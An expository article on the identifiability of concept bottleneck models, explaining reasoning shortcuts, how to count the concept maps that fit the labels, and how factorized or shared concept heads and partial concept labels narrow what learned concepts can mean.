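# Identifiability of concept bottleneck models: how factorized concept heads and partial concept labels narrow what learned concepts can mean

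## Concept bottleneck models and the problem of identifying their concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts a label in two steps. It first maps an input, such as a knee x-ray, to a small set of named concepts, such as "bone spur" and "narrow joint space". It then computes the label, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. The part of the network that outputs the concept values is the *concept head*, and the function from concept values to the label is the *label rule*. The concepts are called a bottleneck because any information from the input that affects the label has to pass through them.

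Early systems of this kind recognized faces and animals, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the idea competitive again. They convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that pushes each unit toward the annotated value of its concept. They tested this on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and an arthritis grade as the label, and on bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing color and the species as the label. On the x-rays, their jointly trained bottleneck model had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (root mean square error 0.418 against 0.441, for grades from 0 to 3). On the birds it did a little worse, misclassifying 19.9% of the photographs against 17.5%.

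### Full, partial and no concept labels

Those results rest on full concept labels: every training example came with its label and with the value of every concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using such data. Independent training fits the head to the annotated concepts and, separately, fits the rule to predict labels from the annotated concepts. Sequential training fits the head first and then fits the rule on the head's own outputs. Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimizing

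$$\text{label loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{concept loss},$$

where the number $\lambda > 0$ sets how heavily errors on the concepts count. As a control they trained the same kind of network with no concept loss at all. The control still has a layer with one unit per concept, but nothing in its training ties any unit to any name. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the x-ray concepts back out of the control, by fitting a linear probe for each concept, the average error was 0.68, against about 0.53 for the independently and sequentially trained bottleneck models.

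Partial concept labels lie between these two cases. Annotators label only some of the examples or some of the concepts, and the concept loss applies only where an annotation exists. Partial labels matter because annotation is expensive. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on these models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) note that fully annotated datasets like those in the early work are rare in practice. Many developers now take concept labels from a pretrained vision-language model, a network that relates images to text, or let training discover concepts without supervision. In the unsupervised case, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), users have to work out for themselves what the model's concepts mean. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) uses a minimal number of annotations to refine bottleneck models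 guided by a vision-language model.

### Why the names have to be right

People build concept bottleneck models because they want to use the concepts for more than predicting labels. A developer who only wanted accurate labels could ignore the problem of identifying concepts and train on labels alone.

A radiologist can inspect the concept values behind a severe grade and see that the model found a bone spur. If the spur is actually an imaging artifact, she can correct that value by hand and let the rule recompute the grade. In simulations by Koh and colleagues, replacing just two predicted x-ray concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A developer can also reuse a trained head for a new task by putting a different rule on top of it.

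All three uses assume that the output named "bone spur" tracks bone spurs. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, which gave concept errors very little weight, and its concepts aligned less well with the annotated ones. Replacing them with the true values to correct the model made its predictions slightly worse. They suggest estimating how well the concepts match by measuring concept accuracy on held-out examples, but that requires concept labels for those examples, which are scarce.

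### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the concepts a model learns don't match their names, with no visible sign of the mismatch. A self-driving car must decide from a camera image whether to stop or go. Its concept head outputs three yes-or-no concepts: red light, green light and pedestrian. Its designers supply the label rule themselves: the car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light. (Models that combine a neural network with explicit logical rules belong to *neuro-symbolic AI*, the source of much of the theory of concept identification.) The designers train the head on images labeled "stop" or "go", with no concept labels.

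Suppose the trained head outputs "red light" whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops when either is present and goes when neither is, so every image gets the correct label. More training images would not expose the fault, because these cases cover every combination of the two concepts. A head that swapped the two concepts would also get every label right.

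This confusion causes problems when people use the concepts. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, the model's explanation would cite a red light that is not there. An engineer trying to prove formally that the car always stops for pedestrians would have to rely on the head's "pedestrian" output, so the proof would be about something other than pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues also imagine reusing the head in an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is in the way. With a pedestrian on the road, the head would output a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance would keep driving.

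Something similar happens with real driving data. Marconato and colleagues trained a neuro-symbolic model on BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Trained on the actions alone, the model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms, here out of 100) of 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. A head trained directly on concept labels scored 60.3 on the concepts. Ordinary difficulty in recognizing these concepts therefore explains part of the shortfall, but leaves about 21 points unexplained. For certain actions, the model trained on actions alone had collapsed all the true concept combinations into a single predicted one.

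### True concepts, predicted concepts and the map between them

To say exactly what has gone wrong, the literature starts from a picture of where the data come from. Behind each example stands a vector of *true concepts* $g = (g_1, \dots, g_k)$, for instance "pedestrian present, light not red". This vector, together with incidental features such as handwriting or weather, generates the input $x$. The same vector determines the label, $y = \beta^*(g)$, where $\beta^*$ is the true label rule. The training data contain $x$ and $y$, and they contain $g$ only where an annotator has recorded some of it. (Koh and colleagues use the letter $g$ for the concept head; the later theory reserves it for the true concepts.)

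The model takes $x$, produces predicted concepts $c = f(x)$ with its head $f$, and then applies its own label rule $\beta$. That rule may be given in advance, as in the car, or the model may learn it along with the concepts, which brings further ways to go wrong. Since $x$ itself comes from $g$, every head also defines a function from true concepts to predicted ones. This is the *concept map* $\alpha$. If the head gives the same answer on all inputs that share the same true concepts, $\alpha(g)$ is simply that answer. If its answers vary, or if it outputs probabilities, $\alpha(g)$ is the average

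$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(x \mid g)}\,[f(x)],$$

a probability distribution over concept vectors, where the average runs over all inputs that $g$ can generate. The intended concept map is the identity: what goes in as "pedestrian" comes out as "pedestrian". The faulty car has a different one, which sends (pedestrian, no red light) to (no pedestrian, red light).

This change of view removes weather, camera angles and pixels from the problem, leaving a function between two finite sets. The simplification depends on some assumptions, which Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* for models with either given or learned rules.

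The first assumption is that the true concepts $g$ can be recovered unambiguously from the input $x$. This fails if, for example, a pedestrian is completely hidden behind a truck. The second is that the concepts determine the label, so two scenes with the same true concepts always get the same label. A further assumption is that the model has as many concepts as the world has, with the same possible values. A driving model with no concept for cyclists violates this if cyclists also make the car stop. This assumption is easier to overlook because papers often build it into the notation. All three assumptions hold by construction in many benchmark tasks but are much less safe elsewhere, which limits any guarantee that relies on them.

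The *support* is the set of true concept combinations that occur in the training data. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, that combination lies outside the support, and the labels do not directly constrain the head's output for it.

### Two running examples

Two smaller tasks are easier to analyze exactly than the car example. In both, the label rule is known and every combination of true concepts occurs in training, unless a restriction is mentioned.

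The *XOR task* has two true concepts, each a single bit. The label is their exclusive or, so $y = 1$ if the bits differ and $y = 0$ if they are equal. Marconato and colleagues use a three-bit version, where the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1.

In the *digit-parity task*, the input is a pair of images of handwritten digits from 0 to 3. The true concepts are the two digits, and the label records whether their sum is even or odd, so a 2 and a 3 give "odd". Bortolotti and colleagues use the same task with all ten digits and call it MNIST-SumParity (MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digit images). They point out that a model can report 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one and still get every label right, because the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of its terms.

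### What it means to identify a concept

A concept map is *admissible* if it satisfies every constraint that the labels, the architecture and any concept labels impose. With the true rule fixed and only labels to go on, the requirement is

$$\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the support.}$$

The identity map is always admissible. The concepts are *exactly identifiable* if every admissible map agrees with the identity on the support. A model that fits the data perfectly must then have the intended concepts on everything it was trained on. When the label rule is fixed, an admissible map that differs from the identity is a *reasoning shortcut*.

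This definition assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a shortcut is an ambiguity that remains even when small samples and failed optimization are ruled out. In the overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that labels alone cannot identify the concepts when the rule sends different concept vectors to the same label and the head is flexible enough to compute any function. If a vector $g$ occurs in the data and another vector $g'$ has the same label, a head can output $g'$ whenever the truth is $g$ and be right everywhere else. All its labels are then correct, even though its concepts are wrong wherever the truth is $g$. Useful label rules nearly always discard some detail, so this result covers most tasks of interest, but it does not give the number of wrong maps or show which extra constraints would remove them.

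Exact identifiability is sometimes more than one needs. In the XOR task, a head could flip both bits, reporting 0 for 1 and 1 for 0. The labels would stay correct, since two bits are equal exactly when their flipped versions are. With the rule and the names fixed in advance, this is a reasoning shortcut, and anyone who reads the outputs at face value will be wrong about every bit. But the outputs still contain all the information, and a few annotated examples would reveal the flip. The parity head in the digit task loses information because it merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, and no renaming can separate them.

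*Identifiability up to renaming* captures this difference. It holds if every pair of concept map and label rule that fits the data can differ from the true pair only by a reordering of the concepts and a one-to-one recoding of each concept's values, with the label rule undoing both. In the notation of Bortolotti and colleagues, who call a model of this kind one with the "intended semantics",

$$\alpha = \psi \circ P_\pi, \qquad \beta = \beta^* \circ P_\pi^{-1} \circ \psi^{-1},$$

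where $P_\pi$ reorders the concepts and $\psi$ recodes each one separately. This weaker notion is the natural target when the model learns its own label rule without concept labels, because then no output has a name to begin with and users have to match outputs to meanings afterwards. When the model has the intended semantics, that matching can succeed exactly. The two faulty cars fall on different sides of this line: the head that swaps pedestrians and red lights has only renamed them, and the head that reports both as red lights has lost the distinction. In the ambulance, before anyone has corrected the names, they are equally dangerous.

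### Words for the remedies

The ways of ruling out unwanted maps go by several names. Neuro-symbolic papers call a *factorized concept head* a *disentangled* architecture. In such a head, each predicted concept depends on only one true concept, usually because the head processes one part of the input at a time, such as a single digit image. The same papers also call a head "factorized" when its probability for a whole concept vector is the product of one probability per concept. This is a different property, and a head can have it while still combining information from different parts of the input. Partial concept labels appear as *concept supervision on a subset*, which can mean a subset of the concepts, the examples, or both.

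*Stratified concept labels* is not a standard term in this literature. It borrows from stratified sampling in statistics, where a survey includes respondents from every group in a population. Here a group, or *stratum*, consists of concept values, or whole concept vectors, that the task labels do not distinguish. In the digit-parity task, 0 and 2 form one stratum and 1 and 3 the other, because digits in the same stratum have the same parity. Concept labels are stratified if a limited number of them are distributed so that every stratum receives some. If an annotator labels a hundred images that show only 0s and 2s, those labels do not help distinguish 1 from 3.

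## Counting the concept maps that fit the labels

In 2023 Marconato and colleagues showed how to calculate the exact number of concept maps that fit the labels. Their basic count covers the simplest case, in which the designers supply the true label rule and the concept head is unrestricted, meaning that it can compute any function of the whole input.

If the input reveals the true concepts and these determine the label, each perfectly fitting head that gives one definite answer for all inputs with the same $g$ corresponds to exactly one admissible map $\alpha$. Counting such heads therefore amounts to counting maps. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of maps that the head can realize, the number of admissible ones is

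$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the support}\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is Theorem 2 of the paper. The identity map always contributes 1, so a task in which every combination of concepts occurs has one reasoning shortcut for each unit above 1.

### A product over the labels

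For an unrestricted head there is no need to check the maps one by one. What the head outputs for one concept vector places no limit on what it outputs for another, so the choices multiply. Let $n_y$ be the number of concept vectors that the rule sends to label $y$, and suppose that all of them occur in training. The head can send each of these $n_y$ vectors to any of the same $n_y$ vectors without changing a label, which gives $n_y^{n_y}$ possibilities for that label. Across all labels, the number of admissible maps is

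$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y}.$$

In the XOR task, the concept vectors (0,0) and (1,1) have label 0, while (0,1) and (1,0) have label 1. There are four ways to map each pair into itself: keep both vectors fixed, swap them, send both to the first, or send both to the second. So $2^2 \cdot 2^2 = 16$ maps fit the labels. Four of them are one-to-one, and these are just renamings: the identity, swapping the two bits, flipping both bits, and doing both. The other twelve merge concept vectors that the head should keep distinct.

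The numbers grow quickly with the number of concept vectors. Take the task of adding two handwritten digits from 0 to 9. Only (0,0) gives the sum 0, two pairs give the sum 1, and so on up to ten pairs for the sum 9, after which the numbers fall back to a single pair for 18. The product is

$$\left(1^1 \cdot 2^2 \cdots 9^9\right)^2 \cdot 10^{10} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{78}.$$

Without labels, the head could implement any of the $100^{100} = 10^{200}$ maps from digit pairs to digit pairs. Only about one in $2 \times 10^{121}$ of these maps fits the labels.

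| Task, with every combination in training | Concept vectors per label | Admissible maps |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR | 2 and 2 | 16 |
| Car with two concepts, pedestrian and red light | 3 for "stop", 1 for "go" | 27 |
| Three-bit XOR | 4 and 4 | 65,536 |
| Parity of two digits from 0 to 3 | 8 and 8 | about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Sum of two digits from 0 to 9 | from 1 to 10 | about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ |

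### When labels alone are enough

The product equals 1 only if every $n_y$ equals 1. If some combinations are missing from training, only the labels that occur matter, but $n_y$ still counts every vector that the head could output. Suppose no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together. The head can still output that combination for a lone pedestrian, and the car will stop. So labels alone identify an unrestricted head only if each observed label has exactly one concept vector.

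That condition is very demanding. If it holds, the label encodes the whole concept vector, so training on labels amounts to training on full concept annotations. More commonly, only some labels determine their concept vectors. In the digit-sum task, the sums 0 and 18 each come from a single pair, so every admissible map gets (0,0) and (9,9) right, but the sums don't determine the other 98 pairs. In the two-concept car example, "go" implies no pedestrian and no red light.

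Training need not pick among the admissible maps at random, so a large count doesn't guarantee that it will end in a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues tested how often it does on three-bit XOR and on the digit-sum task, with every combination of concepts in the training set. They used three methods that build a known rule into training: DeepProbLog, which computes label probabilities with a logic program; the Semantic Loss, which penalizes concepts that contradict the label; and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. For each method, they trained models until 30 fit the labels almost perfectly. On XOR, they fed the true bits directly into the network, which ruled out image recognition errors, and all the models still learned a shortcut. On digit sums, the share with a shortcut was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor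 Networks.

About a sixth of the Semantic Loss models learned the intended map. If training drew uniformly from $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ maps, practically none would have, so something in training evidently favors the intended map, though far too weakly to rely on.

### Missing combinations and the even-odd digit task

Each combination missing from the training data removes one condition from the formula. If (1,1) never occurs in the XOR task, the head has two choices for each of the three remaining vectors and four for (1,1), so the number of admissible maps rises from 16 to 32. Because an unrestricted head treats each combination separately, a missing combination adds freedom only in what the head does on that combination.

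Missing combinations add more ambiguity when the full set would force the head to be consistent across combinations. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a version of the digit-sum task, for example, the training set contains only eight pairs of digits, each in both orders, or 16 of the 100 ordered pairs. Four consist of even digits (0+6, 2+8, 4+6, 4+8) and four of odd digits (1+5, 3+7, 1+9, 3+9). Suppose the head reads one digit image at a time with the same network, so that $\alpha$ sends single digits to single digits. If all 100 pairs occurred, the doubles would make $\alpha$ the identity, because $\alpha(d) + \alpha(d) = 2d$ forces $\alpha(d) = d$. But the 16 pairs include no doubles and no pair that mixes an even digit with an odd one.

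Write $a$ for the digit that the head reports when it sees a 4. The four even sums then determine its answers for the other even digits:

$$\alpha(6) = 10 - a, \quad \alpha(8) = 12 - a, \quad \alpha(2) = a - 2, \quad \alpha(0) = a - 4.$$

All five answers lie between 0 and 9 exactly when $a$ is one of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The odd digits likewise leave six possibilities. Since no training pair connects the two groups, the possibilities multiply to $6 \cdot 6 = 36$ maps, of which 35 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues give $7 \cdot 7 = 49$ for this task, which seems to be a slip, since their own equations have six solutions for each group. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) also found 35 shortcuts by computer enumeration.

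One of the 35 maps keeps all ten digits distinct. It adds 5 to every digit below 5 and subtracts 5 from every other digit, so a 4 becomes a 9 and an 8 becomes a 3. Every training pair contains one digit from each group, so the two changes cancel. For example, $4 + 8$ becomes $9 + 3$, which is still 12. A pair such as $0 + 1$ would expose the error, since the head would output 5 and 6, which sum to 11 instead of 1.

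Models trained on this task do fall into such shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained heads that read each digit separately and averaged the results over ten runs. With the Semantic Loss, the F1 score out of 100 was 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. With Logic Tensor Networks, it was 98.1 on the sums and 0.3 on the digits. The equations predict digit scores this close to zero, because a model with any wrong value of $a$ misreads all five even digits, and the same holds for the odd ones.

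### Four causes

Each part of the counting formula corresponds to something a developer can change, and Marconato and colleagues use this to name four causes of reasoning shortcuts. The label rule $\beta^*$ fixes how many concept vectors share a label. The support determines how many conditions a map has to meet. The training objective determines what counts as a perfect fit. The formula requires only correct labels because the objective scores nothing else, and an extra term in the objective would add a condition. The architecture of the head determines $\mathcal{A}$, the set of maps in the sum.

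They consider the rule the main cause. For the driving dataset BDD-OIA, they counted the concept combinations behind the decision to move forward or stop. One combination leads to neither action, seven lead to moving forward, and 280 lead to stopping. An unrestricted head therefore has $7^7 \cdot 280^{280}$ admissible maps for this decision alone, a number with 692 digits.

But the rule leads to shortcuts only if the head is also flexible enough to learn them, as the proof in the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues assumes. In the digit-sum task, for example, the rule is the same whether the head processes the two images together or one at a time. With all pairs in training, $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ maps fit the labels when the head processes the images together, but only one fits when it processes them one at a time.

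### Shortcuts as symmetries

The formula gives the number of shortcuts but does little to explain where they come from. Takemura and colleagues treat the concept map as the unknown in a *constraint satisfaction problem*, in which the task is to find values for some variables that meet a list of conditions. The digit tasks have one variable per digit. For example, $\phi(n_3)$ is the head's output for images of a 3. (Their $\phi$ corresponds to $\alpha$, for a head that processes one image at a time.) The conditions come from the training sums, and every solution other than the intended one is a shortcut.

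Many shortcuts in this framework come from symmetries, that is, from ways to permute the reported values that leave all the conditions true. One source of symmetry is easy to see if one draws a graph with a node for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a condition. Takemura and colleagues give an example with the digits 0 to 3 and only two conditions:

$$\phi(n_0) + \phi(n_3) = 3, \qquad \phi(n_1) + \phi(n_2) = 3.$$

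The graph has two unconnected pieces. The head can map 0 to any of the four digits, and that choice determines where it maps 3. If it has to use every digit exactly once, two digits remain for the other piece, and it can assign them in either order. This gives $4 \cdot 2 = 8$ solutions, seven of which are shortcuts. For instance, the head can swap 1 and 2 and leave 0 and 3 unchanged. The even-odd task has the same structure, with the even digits in one piece and the odd digits in the other.

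Connecting the pieces doesn't always help. Suppose that there are three digits, 0 to 2, and that the conditions use arithmetic modulo 3, in which 2 + 1 wraps around to 0:

$$\phi(n_1) \equiv \phi(n_0) + 1, \qquad \phi(n_2) \equiv \phi(n_1) + 1 \pmod 3.$$

The graph is now connected, but the conditions fix only the steps between the values, not the starting value. The head can therefore report any of the three rotations (0,1,2), (1,2,0) or (2,0,1) for the three digits.

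Takemura and colleagues call a set of conditions *discriminative* if swapping two values in a valid map never produces another valid map. They prove that the one-to-one solution can be unique only if the conditions are discriminative. The modular conditions in this example are discriminative but still have two shortcuts, because getting from one solution to another means moving three values at once. A disconnected graph does not always produce shortcuts either. In the MNIST-Half task, which uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4, the graph has two pieces but there is only one one-to-one solution. Takemura and colleagues leave open which general conditions would guarantee uniqueness.

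These theoretical results all count only bijective maps, which use each value exactly once. Takemura and colleagues defend the restriction as natural for classification, where each output should stand for a different concept. But label training alone does not prevent a head from merging concepts, so the restriction can hide real shortcuts. In MNIST-Half, a head could report 3 for a 2, 2 for a 3 and 3 for a 4. All the sums would be correct even though the head had merged 2 with 4. In their experiments, Takemura and colleagues also count without the restriction and find two shortcuts in this task. For the even-odd task, the restriction lowers the number from 35 to 1. Finding no shortcuts among bijective maps therefore establishes identifiability only if something else in the training rules out merging.

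### How hard counting is, and how software does it

For small tasks, a developer can work out the count by hand, as above. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the intended map is the only bijective solution is *coNP-complete*, so there is probably no efficient method that works for all tasks. Anyone can quickly check a second solution that disproves uniqueness, but there is no known proof of uniqueness that is always short and quick to check. Counting the shortcuts is *#P-complete*, as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true.

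Both proofs translate logical formulas into concept tasks. Each variable of the formula becomes a pair of outputs that take the values "true" and "false" in either order, so every permitted concept map encodes one assignment of truth values. The intended map encodes the assignment in which everything is true, and the conditions require any other map to satisfy the formula. An extra variable, which the formula requires to be false, ensures that the intended map never encodes a satisfying assignment. The number of shortcuts then equals the number of ways to satisfy the original formula, so a fast method for counting shortcuts would also count satisfying assignments quickly. These are worst-case results, so particular tasks may still be easy.

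The same connection works in the other direction, allowing software to count the maps. The maps can be encoded as a formula with a yes-or-no variable for each statement of the form "$\alpha$ sends $g$ to $c$". The formula requires exactly one such statement to hold for each $g$ and forbids those that would change a label. Each way to satisfy it is one admissible map, so a program that counts satisfying assignments, called a *model counter*, also counts maps. This is unnecessary for an unrestricted head, because the product formula gives the answer once the $n_y$ are known. It is useful for restricted heads, for which Marconato and colleagues found no compact formula and suggested model counting instead. When an exact count would take too long, an approximate model counter can estimate it. The counter adds random conditions that each cut the set of solutions roughly in half, counts the few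 solutions that remain, and scales the number back up.

rsbench, a benchmark suite for studying reasoning shortcuts, includes a counting tool of this kind called count-rss. Developers can use such a tool before training a model, because the count depends on the task and the type of head, not on a trained network. According to Takemura and colleagues, rsbench's approximate method lists every possible vector of true concepts and encodes the problem as a logical formula. They count 3,125 vectors for MNIST-Half, which is manageable, but about 387 million for Kandinsky, a task about patterns of geometric figures with 18 three-valued concepts. They consider listing that many infeasible.

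Their own program avoids the list by passing the conditions to a general-purpose logic solver. It excludes the intended map and searches for up to 10,000 other solutions. On eight rsbench tasks, each search took about half a second or less. A developer who only wants to know whether the concepts are identifiable can stop at the first alternative.

Without the bijectivity restriction, the search reached its limit on four of the eight tasks, including BDD-OIA. For these four, Takemura and colleagues wrote the conditions from two to eight made-up examples instead of the full training data, and they reduced Kandinsky to eight concepts. More examples can only remove solutions, so if the search finds no shortcut with a few examples, there is none with the full data either. But the full data could rule out some of the 10,000 solutions found for BDD-OIA with eight examples.

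## Factorized concept heads

An unrestricted head can label the same image differently depending on the image next to it. In the digit-sum task, it might label a 3 correctly when the other digit is a 6, but label 3 and 5 as 1 and 7, which have the same sum. Every shortcut among the $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ maps that fit the digit sums relies on coordinated errors like these. A network that receives only the left digit can't coordinate its errors with the right digit.

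In a factorized head, each predicted concept depends on only one true concept, so the concept map splits into one function per concept:

$$\alpha(g) = (\alpha_1(g_1), \dots, \alpha_k(g_k)).$$

In a *shared head*, all these functions are also the same, $\alpha_1 = \dots = \alpha_k$. Sharing makes sense only if the concepts have the same possible values with the same meanings, as with two digits but not a digit and a color.

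Both restrictions shrink the set $\mathcal{A}$ of maps that the head can realize, even without any labels. With $k$ concepts of $m$ values each, there are $(m^k)^{m^k}$ maps from concept vectors to concept vectors. A factorized head can realize $(m^m)^k$ of them, and a shared head can realize $m^m$. For two digits from 0 to 9, these numbers are $10^{200}$, $10^{20}$ and $10^{10}$.

### How developers build one

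Factorization is easiest when the input already comes in parts. In the digit tasks, each digit has its own image, so a developer can train one network for the left image and another for the right. The developer can instead apply a single network to both images, which gives a shared head. Sharing reduces the data needed, because each training pair gives the network two images to learn from.

A picture of several objects needs an extra step to separate them. An object detector can crop the image around each object. Alternatively, *slot attention* divides the image's features among a fixed number of vectors, called slots, each of which should describe one object. The same network then processes each crop or slot. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual* (Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel, 2026) uses slots for scenes of simple geometric objects.

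When the inputs are separate images, the architecture also determines which output belongs to which part of the input. An unrestricted head can swap the two digits without changing their sum, but a factorized head can't, because its first output doesn't receive the second image. Detected objects come in no particular order, so a developer has to match outputs to objects another way. Tiwari and colleagues pair slots with annotated objects using an algorithm that finds the best overall matching.

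### Values that a factorized head cannot merge

Suppose that every combination of concepts occurs in training, and that changing concept $i$ from $a$ to $b$ changes the label for at least one setting of the other concepts. Then a factorized head that fits the labels must output different values for $a$ and $b$. Its other outputs depend only on the concepts that have not changed, so if it output the same value for $a$ and $b$, its output vector would not change either. The label rule would then compute the same label for both, and that label would be wrong for one of them.

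This argument does not apply to an unrestricted head, because such a head can adjust its other outputs at the same time. This is how 12 of the 16 maps in the XOR task merge concept vectors.

The remaining maps in the XOR task are easy to find. The condition for correct labels is

$$\alpha_1(g_1) \oplus \alpha_2(g_2) = g_1 \oplus g_2,$$

where $\oplus$ is the exclusive or. Rearranging it gives

$$\alpha_1(g_1) \oplus g_1 = \alpha_2(g_2) \oplus g_2.$$

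The left side does not depend on $g_2$ and the right side does not depend on $g_1$, so both must equal the same constant bit $t$. The head outputs both bits correctly if $t = 0$ and flips both if $t = 1$. Factorization therefore cuts the number of admissible maps from 16 to 2. Sharing doesn't reduce it further, since both remaining maps apply the same function to each bit. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues also find a single remaining shortcut in this case.

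With three bits, each part of the head must again either copy or flip its bit. The label stays correct if the number of flips is even, so the head can flip no bits or any two of the three. That leaves 4 of the original 65,536 maps. A shared head must flip all three bits or none, and flipping all three changes the label, so only the intended map remains.

For the parity of two digits from 0 to 3, the XOR argument applies to the parities that the head reports, so either both parts of the head preserve parity or both reverse it. In either case, each part can report either of two values for each of the four digits. Separate heads therefore have $2 \cdot 2^4 \cdot 2^4 = 512$ admissible maps, and a shared head has $2 \cdot 2^4 = 32$. Only 8 of those 32 keep all four digits distinct. With ten digits, a shared head still has $2 \cdot 5^{10}$ admissible maps, about 19.5 million.

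| Task | Unrestricted head | Separate heads | Shared head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Three-bit XOR | 65,536 | 4 | 1 |
| Parity of two digits from 0 to 3 | about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 512 | 32 |
| Sum of two digits from 0 to 9 | about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ | 1 | 1 |
| The same sum, trained on the 16 even-odd pairs | about $2.5 \times 10^{182}$ | 1,296 | 36 |

Some of the surviving maps replace a concept value with another that always gives the same label, such as 0 with 2 in the parity task. The others change several concepts at once in ways that cancel out in the label, such as flipping both bits in XOR. If the label is only the last digit of a sum, so that 7 and 8 give 5, one part of the head can add a fixed number $t$ to every digit, wrapping around after 9, while the other part subtracts it. This leaves ten maps, one for each $t$ from 0 to 9. A shared head has to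 add $t$ on both sides, which works only if $2t$ is a multiple of 10, so $t$ must be 0 or 5. More inputs of the same kind cannot remove such maps, but a concept label on a single digit would remove the shift by 5.

### Why digit sums identify the digits

Full sums rule out these shifts because digits have a smallest value. Suppose that separate heads read the two images and that the training set contains all 100 pairs. The pair (0,0) has the sum 0, so

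$$\alpha_1(0) + \alpha_2(0) = 0.$$

Neither output can be negative, so both are 0. Now take any digit $a$ on the left and a 0 on the right:

$$\alpha_1(a) + \alpha_2(0) = a, \quad \text{so} \quad \alpha_1(a) = a.$$

Similarly, putting the 0 on the left gives $\alpha_2(b) = b$ for every digit $b$. The only admissible map is therefore the identity, so the digits can be identified from sums alone. The proof uses only the 19 pairs that contain a 0.

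The ten doubles, from 0+0 to 9+9, are also enough for a shared head, but not for separate heads. Given two 3s, for instance, separate heads could output any of the seven pairs that sum to 6. Multiplying the possibilities for all ten doubles gives 893,025 maps.

The doubles point to a general condition for shared heads, which Marconato and colleagues take in the overview from a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues. A label rule on $k$ objects is *k-unambiguous* if inputs that repeat one value always get different labels for different values:

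$$\beta^*(c, \dots, c) \neq \beta^*(c', \dots, c') \quad \text{whenever } c \neq c'.$$

When all objects have the value $c$, a shared head must give the same answer for each of them. If the rule gives a different label for each repeated value, $c$ is the only repeated answer with the correct label. The labels therefore identify the concepts, provided the repeated inputs occur in training. Digit sums and three-bit XOR give each repeated value a different label, but two-bit XOR doesn't, because (0,0) and (1,1) both have the label 0.

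A rule can fail the condition and still identify the concepts if the training set is varied enough. Suppose the label is the left digit minus the right digit, so all ten doubles have the label 0. Only the pair (9,0) has the label 9, which identifies those two digits, and the remaining pairs with a 0 determine the others. The failure matters when the training set is less favorable. For example, if every training pair were a double of the same digit, such as (3,3), a head that always reported some other digit would fit perfectly.

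From this condition, Wang and colleagues also derive a finite-data guarantee for a rule on $k$ objects, which bounds the share of misread objects by a constant times the $k$-th root of the share of wrong labels. The number of training examples needed to push concept errors below $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^k$. The exponent is $k$ because the guarantee relies on repeated inputs, and a head that misreads a fraction $\varepsilon$ of images misreads all $k$ images in an input only about $\varepsilon^k$ of the time. The bound is pessimistic for digit sums, since misreading one digit is enough to change the sum.

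### Experiments with factorized heads

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues ran their three-bit XOR and digit-sum experiments with both unrestricted and factorized heads. For XOR, the unrestricted head was a small network that took all three bits at once. The factorized head was a linear layer with one weight and one bias, and their analysis uses the same function for all three bits. For digit sums, the unrestricted head took both digits as one wide image and produced 20 outputs, ten for each digit. The factorized head applied a single network to each digit separately and then joined the results.

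All the XOR models and most of the digit-sum models with unrestricted heads had learned a shortcut, but with factorized heads, none of the 30 near-perfect models for each method had learned one on either task.

The single-digit network had twice as many channels in each convolutional layer as the network that read both digits, so a weaker network doesn't explain the difference on digit sums. Conditionally independent outputs don't explain it either, because the unrestricted DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss heads already had them. The result matches the prediction from the counts, since one map survives in each task. On XOR, though, this prediction depends on sharing the head, because three separate heads would have had three shortcuts available. The experiment doesn't show how often separate heads would have learned one of them. It also covers only models that reached a near-perfect fit, so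 it doesn't measure whether factorization makes such a fit easier to reach.

### When the data leave gaps

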